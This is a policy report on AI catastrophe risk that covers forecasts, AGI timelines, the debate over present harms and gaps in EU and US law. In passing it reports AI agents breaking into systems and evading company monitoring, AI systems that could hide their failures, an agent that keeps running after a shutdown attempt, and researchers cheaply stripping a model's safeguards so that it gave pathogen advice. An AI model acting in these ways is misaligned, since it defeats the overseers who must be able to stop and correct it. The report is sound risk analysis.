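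In 1975 all six conditions plausibly held for genetically altered bacteria. Bacteria multiply, so nobody could have recalled them after an escape, and they might have spread worldwide. Even the first escape could have been disastrous. No university could have paid for the damage from a pandemic, scientists were racing to publish, and one careless laboratory would have been enough. But the danger turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared. The US government adopted guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the evidence improved, and by 1982 it had approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

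Thus a technology can meet every condition and still be fairly safe, because the conditions describe what would happen if the feared danger were real and do not measure how likely it is. The precautions were still reasonable, since most of the research resumed within a year and the rules were easy to loosen. They were also easier to enforce than a similar agreement on AI would be, because officials could withdraw the government grants that many of the biologists depended on, while the leading AI companies rely mainly on private money.

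### Applying the conditions to AI

AI systems differ so much that the answers have to be worked out for each kind:

| Condition | Biased hiring tool | Open-weight model with dangerous abilities | AI that improves its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm | Only for some victims | True of the release, uncertain for the harm | True if people lose control for good |
| It strikes everywhere at once | Unlikely | Possible with a pathogen, less likely with hacking | Possible |
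| Small failures give no useful warning | False if someone tests the tool | Partly true | Disputed |
| The responsible party could not pay | Usually false | True of a very large attack | True of a very large disaster |
| Careful developers lose out | Sometimes true | Often true | True |
| Very few actors are enough | False for a permanent loss | Depends on the skill an attack requires | Probably true |

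The hiring tool most clearly causes repairable harm. Researchers can detect the bias by submitting matched résumés, the developer can correct it, and a court can order compensation. The main doubt is about scale. If most large employers used the same tool, an applicant rejected by one might be rejected by nearly all, and Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulation is a reason to watch for wider effects. But a country could still switch the tool off. Waiting for evidence of harm would not endanger humanity, though it would be unfair to applicants when testing the tool before use is fairly cheap.

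An open-weight model is harder to classify, because its release is irreversible even if the harm it causes can be repaired. Engineers could repair computer systems after criminals used such a model to attack them, but a pathogen made with its help might cause irreparable harm. Bostrom compares two projects, each of which would take five moderately skilled people a year. If the result were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a pathogen that could kill billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

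The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices little measurable help, suggests that practical skill was still a barrier. That could change with a later model, or when people find better ways to use an already public one. A warning would then come too late for that release, although it could improve the next one. A government could require developers to offer a new model only through their own computers for several months before publishing its weights. Misuse during that time would give a warning while the developer could still withdraw the model. However, outside researchers and defenders would have to wait for a copy they could run and modify themselves.

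An AI system that improves its successors is the most uncertain case and possibly the most dangerous. Each new generation might behave in ways the last one did not, so the risk of permanent loss could accumulate with each generation instead of each year. If each generation carried a 1% chance of permanent loss of control and a company produced one every month, the cumulative risk would reach 39% in just over four years. Nobody knows the true figure, and it could be zero, but faster development would leave less time to learn from each generation before the next.

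People disagree most about how much warning there will be. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were useful warnings because they revealed weaknesses in both companies' monitoring that the companies could correct. There will probably be many more such incidents before anything irreversible happens if AI keeps improving gradually, but there may be few if it starts improving very fast or if AI systems learn to hide their failures. A period without incidents would be hard to interpret, because the systems could have become either safer or better at avoiding detection. Narayanan and Kapoor would also doubt that people could permanently lose control of AI, and if they are right, this case is much closer to the repairable harm of leaded petrol than to permanent loss.

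A government could act before settling that dispute by requiring outside tests between model generations and making companies keep an older, better understood model ready for use. That would give people more time to notice a failure and a model to go back to. But if only one country adopted these rules, its companies might fall behind, and the most advanced systems might then come from a country without such rules.

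## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can the estimates guide law?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are people's judgements, not measurements. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, they range from about one in a thousand to one in five. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how surveys word the question and who answers it.

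### What forecasters expect now

The most recent estimates come from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be more than 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

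| Catastrophe by | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The forecasts for both scenarios concern catastrophic risk, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people.

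The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The Minab strike killed about three times the 50-death threshold, so such an event may already have happened, depending on how large a part AI must play for it to count as AI-driven. The panelists answered after the strike and presumably didn't count it.

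Definitions also explain why experts seem to contradict each other. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. That is at least ten times the panel's figure for the same year. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so a single cyberattack that caused $100 billion in damage would qualify.

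### When will AI surpass human experts?

The panel's forecasts of danger rise steeply with the speed of AI progress, so much of the disagreement about danger may be disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050.

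Six months later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published far earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Before this update, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The group changed its forecast because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause.

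The two sets of dates don't measure quite the same thing, because an AI that can do AI research may not be able to do every other office job. Still, forecasts of slow progress have done badly lately. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

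This makes the rapid column of the table more relevant than it seemed in June. But the 2027 forecast depends heavily on one estimate of one company's progress, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

### What became of the older forecasts

The best-known figure, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about half of them how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16% because a minority gave very high numbers.

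Another group was asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The broader question already includes that outcome, so the narrower one can't be more likely. Yet its median answer was higher, at 10%. Respondents to the same survey also gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give even odds that machines could do every *occupation* until 2116. Wording would not change the answers this much if people had firm probabilities in mind.

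Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI gave an average estimate of about 50% before the event began, in response to a question adapted from this survey. People who go to such events are likely to be worried already. Surveys of AI researchers may have the opposite bias, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

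To get better estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on short-range predictions) tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Some of the tournament's shorter forecasts can now be checked. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects like clean energy and bioweapons,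 the two groups did about equally well, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. These results therefore don't show that the experts' 3% is the better estimate of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discuss their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the skeptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much toward the other.

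### Why do so few researchers name extinction as their top worry?

In April 2026 a feature in *Nature* reported that only about 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. The paper came out in March 2026, but researchers had answered in June and July 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

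The existential category made up 3.4% of the answers. Another 4.0% were about alignment and control, and 1.0% were about humans losing their power to act, so some people who fear a takeover were probably counted in those categories. The most common worry, malicious use, made up only 10.6% of the answers, and bias made up 4.5%. These figures count only top worries, so a low share doesn't mean that the other AI researchers think a risk is unimportant.

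A top worry and a probability are different measures. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation as the top worry, because it is certain and already here, while one who puts it at 0.1% might name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. The 3% and the 5% are therefore compatible and could even describe the same people. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' top worry. But it can't establish O’Donovan and colleagues' further conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", because the question allowed only one answer.

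### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine how someone could arrive at a trustworthy number. A car insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class because nothing sufficiently like it has happened. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI would destroy humanity.

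That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Calibration is very hard to check for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 38 unrelated disasters, each with a true chance of 0.01%. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and the forecaster will look sensible despite having overestimated each risk a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a state restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which an expert's hunch does not provide.

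The tournament supports them on calibration, and the wording effects are what one would expect if people were making up numbers on the spot. But a legislature that refuses to put a number on the risk is still judging it, because passing no law means acting as if the danger were small enough to leave alone. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write in *AI Risk Skepticism* that a risk being hard to predict does not make it impossible to prepare for.

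The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Neither figure came from large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The shuttle failed catastrophically twice in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was far better than management's. An estimate of extinction risk could not be checked against a record like this, because extinction could happen only once.

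One objection is that a low enough bar would forbid almost everything, since anyone can imagine a disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but this relies on the same kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, which weakens his reply. Price also compares emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. A law that shuts down a company's research has something in common with both. His principle is a good argument for investigating the danger but a much weaker one for any particular ban.

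The philosopher David Thorstad doubts both the size of the risk and the value at stake. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he questions whether AI could improve itself explosively, because new ideas get harder to find and research can go only as fast as its slowest step. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, but a doubling is far less than the explosive growth Thorstad questions.

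*High Risk, Low Reward* challenges the view that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else because the future could be so long. Suppose each century of human life is worth *v*, and the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of what follows is *v*/*r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* therefore gains *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*. The gain does not depend on *r*, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but shortens the expected future in proportion. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect five more centuries after this one, and halving this century's risk gains half a century. If the risk is 1%, it can expect a hundred, but halving this century's risk still gains half a century.

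This depends on the risk staying the same forever. If AI is dangerous mainly while people are learning to control it, surviving that period would be worth far more, though someone would have to show that the danger will pass. The dispute may matter less to lawmakers than to philosophers, because preventing a catastrophe that would kill hundreds of millions of living people would be reason enough to act.

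### What changes between 0.01% and 10%

If each life is valued at $1 million, far less than American agencies use, the panel's kind of catastrophe, with 800 million deaths, would be a loss of $800 trillion. In an example with invented costs and effects, compulsory testing and monitoring costs $5 billion and reduces the risk by a tenth, while a long pause costs $2 trillion and halves it.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit of testing | Expected benefit of a pause |
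|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| 0.1% | $80 billion | $400 billion |
| 1% | $800 billion | $4 trillion |
| 10% | $8 trillion | $40 trillion |

Testing is worth its cost in every row. The pause is a waste of money at 0.1%, breaks even at 0.5% and is much the better policy at 10%, so the case for it depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which hardly affects the case for testing. The pause's effectiveness matters just as much. If the pause reduced the risk by only a hundredth because other countries carried on developing AI, it would not break even until the chance of catastrophe reached 25%.

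Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one. Policies that would qualify include outside tests of frontier models, monitoring of AI agents inside companies, compulsory reports of serious incidents and checks on orders for custom DNA. Even if the chance of a catastrophe on the panel's scale were close to zero, these rules could prevent smaller disasters, which the panel considers more likely than not. A long unconditional pause, a ban on all open-weight models or Bostrom's worldwide surveillance would make sense only at estimates near the top of the range, if at all.

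A government could also prepare for the higher estimates without committing itself, by giving a regulator the power to stop a model's training or release if specified evidence appears. It may want that power soon, since the panel's median forecast was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

The trigger for such a power should be something people can observe, such as an agent that keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. Under many risk frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years is "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If a law used that threshold, AI would already exceed it by the MIT study's definition but fall far below it by the panel's, and companies and their critics would argue over the survey's wording.

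## Does concern about extinction come at the expense of present harms?

A government that takes the higher forecasts of catastrophe seriously will spend money, staff and legislative time that it could have used to address biased benefit checks or fake sexual images. Many critics think this is already happening, and they base the distraction argument on that complaint.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

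- Hype about AI grows, and investors put more money into it.
- Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies get the public to discuss future risks.
- Politicians write bills about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

The remaining premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds if they are all true.

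Critics object to warnings about extinction for different reasons. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote, as Price quotes them, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They worried that such talk encourages countries to race one another and lets a small group of executives crowd out other voices. Gebru distrusts the warnings because many come from people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and legislators' attention away from existing harms.

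Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also questions, on behalf of poorer countries, whose livelihoods people have in mind when they rank extinction first. It gives the example of Kenya, which suffered from organized misinformation before chatbots could write it.

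Critics make three claims about concern over extinction: it makes the public care less about present harms, it leads governments and funders to move money and time away from those harms, and it lets companies gain by steering new rules toward future risks. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others.

### Does talk of extinction change what people worry about?

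In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the prose similar across groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how significant those outcomes would be.

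The experiment in February 2024 had 3,000 American participants, and the one in May had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. In June Hoes and Gilardi repeated the main questions with 4,800 Americans. The headlines about existential risk changed the ratings as follows:

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
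| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 points in May. That fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses. It did not recur in June, but the June experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because it included no Britons and asked each person about every kind of outcome instead of just one. A large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

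Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took existential harm to mean human extinction. A ten-point scale may not capture how much worse people think one outcome is than the other. The experiments measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, and years of alarming news might have a different effect.

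People don't always act on their worries. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial to measure how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

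*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports much the same from a test with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Both projects were meant to help campaigners. The lab had warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

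Concern about extinction seems unlikely to be drawing many people away from other causes, because so few people are drawn to it. But these results do support a different complaint. A group that warns the public about extinction could probably recruit more supporters by talking about jobs or data centers instead, and it might get more laws passed that way.

Campaigners can also combine the two causes. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. PauseAI, which campaigns mainly on extinction, organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms, and the two groups brought equal numbers of people.

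### Did governments and funders change their priorities?

The way to find out whether institutions have changed their priorities is to look at what they fund and which laws they pass. Survey experiments can't show this, however many people take part, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a legislature has a limited number of days in session and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two groups. Institutions also don't simply follow public opinion. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures, using the same message about catastrophe that does badly in trials with the public.

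A 2023 review by Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, found that Google searches for AI ethics rose in the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement, as did searches for most of the prominent critics of present harms. Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to account for general interest in AI. In that model, more searches about extinction were associated with fewer about copyright, more about the Algorithmic Justice League, and little change for most other topics. These associations are weak evidence because something the model left out could explain them.

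In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as in its previous grant, and gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These groups did not lose their funding when extinction became a popular subject. But foundations plan grants months ahead, the review stopped in 2023, and nobody can know how much the same groups would have received if the extinction statement had never appeared.

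Britain offers the critics better evidence. In 2023 the government gave an initial £100 million to a new team working on the safety of frontier models, which became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help all its existing regulators deal with AI. At the summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the organizers said that other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias.

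In Britain, the new money and expertise went mainly to severe risks. This may not have diverted money from present harms, since the government might never have given that £100 million to its other regulators. The renamed institute also began working on present harms from criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse.

American policy shows less sign of a trade-off. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored smaller, specialized models. If fear of extinction had dominated his agenda, he would have done the opposite. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on frontier models in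 the same session. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended its protections against both present harms and dangerous models.

Experts haven't converged on extinction as their main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, and the centralization of power followed with 23.5%. Disinformation, with 22.1%, was about level with dangerous capabilities, with 21.6%. These concerns would be hard to divide between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms.

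### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies exaggerate a future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril thinks this strategy is new. When American cigarette makers met in 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking, they decided to ask for more research, and other industries later copied them.

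Much of the argument that concern about extinction comes at the expense of present harms relies on timing. When the European Commission listed the risks of AI in 2021, it did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which was still under negotiation.

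That sequence fits the theory, but von der Leyen might have wanted a weaker law anyway, for instance to help European companies compete. Kayser-Bril accepts that there was probably no secret plan, and two of the other examples are poor. One is that executives signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause and then ignored it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft never signed it. The other is that Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to stop California from building a high-speed railway, but California started building the railway in 2015.

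OpenAI's own proposals are stronger evidence. In May 2023, about a week before the extinction statement, its leaders called for an international agency to inspect future superintelligent systems. They wanted to exempt less capable models from licences and audits because they thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin treat Altman as the extreme case of an executive who acknowledges catastrophic risk while lobbying against many rules that would apply soon.

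But AI companies also oppose binding rules on catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed. The first target of a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on severe risks from frontier models. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, note that a manifesto popular in Silicon Valley lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

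My best reading of this record would be too generous to either side if it ignored the difference between talk and law.

Companies seem to gain most from warnings that lead to no binding rules. They also can't control how others use those warnings. For example, the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited the threat of civilizational collapse alongside the deaths of users.

Some critics think talk of doom helps AI companies raise money. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* asserts that it frightened investors into funding these companies so as not to be left behind. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Their verdict is not neutral, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized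 the pause letter, but the critics haven't produced evidence for their claim.

Proof that companies profit from concern about extinction would not show that the danger is imaginary. Lock makers profit when burglary statistics worry people, but the statistics may still be correct.

### Can the same rules serve both aims?

Arbel and colleagues think people don't have to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms. They propose systemic regulation, which would add rules on AI as a technology, starting during research and development, to rules on particular uses. Regulators can't track every product that uses a model. People downloaded BERT, a popular language model, 38 million times in February 2024. A rule that applies while a developer is building a model can affect all its later uses, including harmful ones that nobody has foreseen.

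They also expect work on each concern to help with the other. A legislature that has a law on biased or deceptive AI can amend it when a new danger appears, which is easier than starting from nothing. Lawsuits over small failures can expose a faulty system before it does greater damage. Politicians who care little about privacy or discrimination may still support regulation because they fear catastrophe.

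The main weakness of this approach is that many immediate harms don't come from powerful general-purpose models. The Dutch tax administration used a specialized risk score, which a law on frontier models would not have covered. Arbel and colleagues accept that governments will still need separate rules for particular uses. The overlap between the two aims therefore depends on the measure.

Compulsory testing for extinction risks overlaps a good deal with testing for present harms. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can reveal toxic answers, as well as how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. But a chatbot that refuses to help with a pathogen may still reinforce a teenager's despair over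 weeks of conversation, and testers will miss that unless someone tells them to look for it. Résumé filters also need testing on realistic applicants, perhaps long after the developer released the underlying model.

In 2024, Arnold and Toner saw a more basic problem with red teams. The teams mostly improvised and rarely produced measurements that others could repeat or use to compare two models, so companies could pick whichever results looked best. Research on better measurement would help with both kinds of harm.

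Incident reporting could help address both extinction risk and present harms if the law defines an incident broadly enough. Arnold and Toner want a government-funded public system with the power to investigate, like the one in aviation, because volunteers can collect only what becomes public. Such a system could have alerted outsiders when an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet in May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It could also collect cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, which the public now learns about mainly from lawsuits. Companies could leave out these self-harm cases if they had to report only events that threatened a catastrophe.

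Audits for present harms and audits for extinction risk have less in common, since auditing hiring software requires knowledge of statistics and employment law, while auditing a frontier model requires experts in computer security and biology. But both kinds of auditor face the same temptation to please the company that pays them. Enron's auditor approved its misleading accounts, and in 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Arnold and Toner suggest a similar board for AI, which could oversee both kinds of auditor. They also suggest that the American government require independent certification for at least some of the AI systems it buys.

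Protecting whistleblowers may be the best way to address both extinction risk and present harms, because employees can report dangers that tests and audits weren't designed to find. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. In 2024 whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could stop employees from warning officials about safety risks.

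General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who reveals a dangerous but lawful experiment may have no protection. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting warnings about any serious danger to the public. If they protected only warnings of catastrophe, an employee who revealed more limited harms, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook, could still lose their job.

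### Where do the two aims conflict?

Skilled staff are the hardest resource to share. Arnold and Toner describe federal agencies that lack money and people who understand AI. An engineer who spends a month testing a frontier model's hacking skills can't spend it examining a benefits algorithm, and Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's work shows that present harms may be the ones neglected. Higher public salaries would help agencies hire for both kinds of work, but AI companies can usually pay more. A legislature could also reserve part of an agency's budget for each kind of harm, so that work on a frightening new model doesn't use up all the money.

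Technical priorities can also differ. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic text from training data. This may do a lot to protect people from insulting or misjudged output, but people who fear loss of control may expect it to do little to prevent that.

The conflict is sharper over open-weight models. Because open-source development is so hard for regulators to control, Arbel and colleagues count it as an advantage that some rules would deter it. They describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, although getting advice is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

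Outside researchers often need open models to find present harms. When Wilson and Caliskan found that language models favored résumés with white-sounding names, they were using models that anyone can download. If a law had kept those models' weights private, they would have needed the developers' cooperation. But criminals have used open image generators to make sexual images of children, so people who care only about present harms have reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions on open models. A rule that restricts only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would not affect most models used in research, provided the tests for those abilities are good enough.

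Political bargains may be the greatest danger both for people concerned about extinction and for those concerned about present harms, because a legislature can offer one group protection at the other's expense. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that exempted some laws, including those on children's online safety. Child-safety groups thought the exemptions were too weak, Blackburn withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

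The deal might have survived if the exceptions had been stronger, and states would then have lost much of their power to regulate both frontier models and biased hiring software. In December 2025 Trump told officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws. He made an exception for child safety, but none for discrimination by employers or for catastrophic risk.

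## What do present laws cover, and where are the gaps?

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so an AI company's duties there come from state laws, older federal laws and its own promises. In December 2025, Trump asked Congress for a law that would have overridden state AI laws, but Congress never passed it, so those state laws still apply. The European Union has the most comprehensive AI law, but in July 2026 it postponed a large part of that law six days before the part was due to apply.

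### Europe's rules for uses and for models

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses of AI and for powerful models. High-risk uses include hiring, lending, education, policing and public benefits. A company that sells an AI system for one of these uses must check the system's training data, keep technical records and make sure that a person can oversee and overrule it. Public agencies must assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it. National regulators can order a system off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

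Such checks might have exposed the Dutch tax administration's use of nationality before its model scored any families. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the AI Omnibus moved that date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the amendment from a larger package and rushed it through so that it would take effect before the original date.

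The European Commission wanted the duties to wait until technical standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU's other lawmakers insisted on fixed dates, so people at least know when protection should start. But a system already on sale by the deadline is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, so a company could launch a résumé filter in November 2027 and avoid the rules for years.

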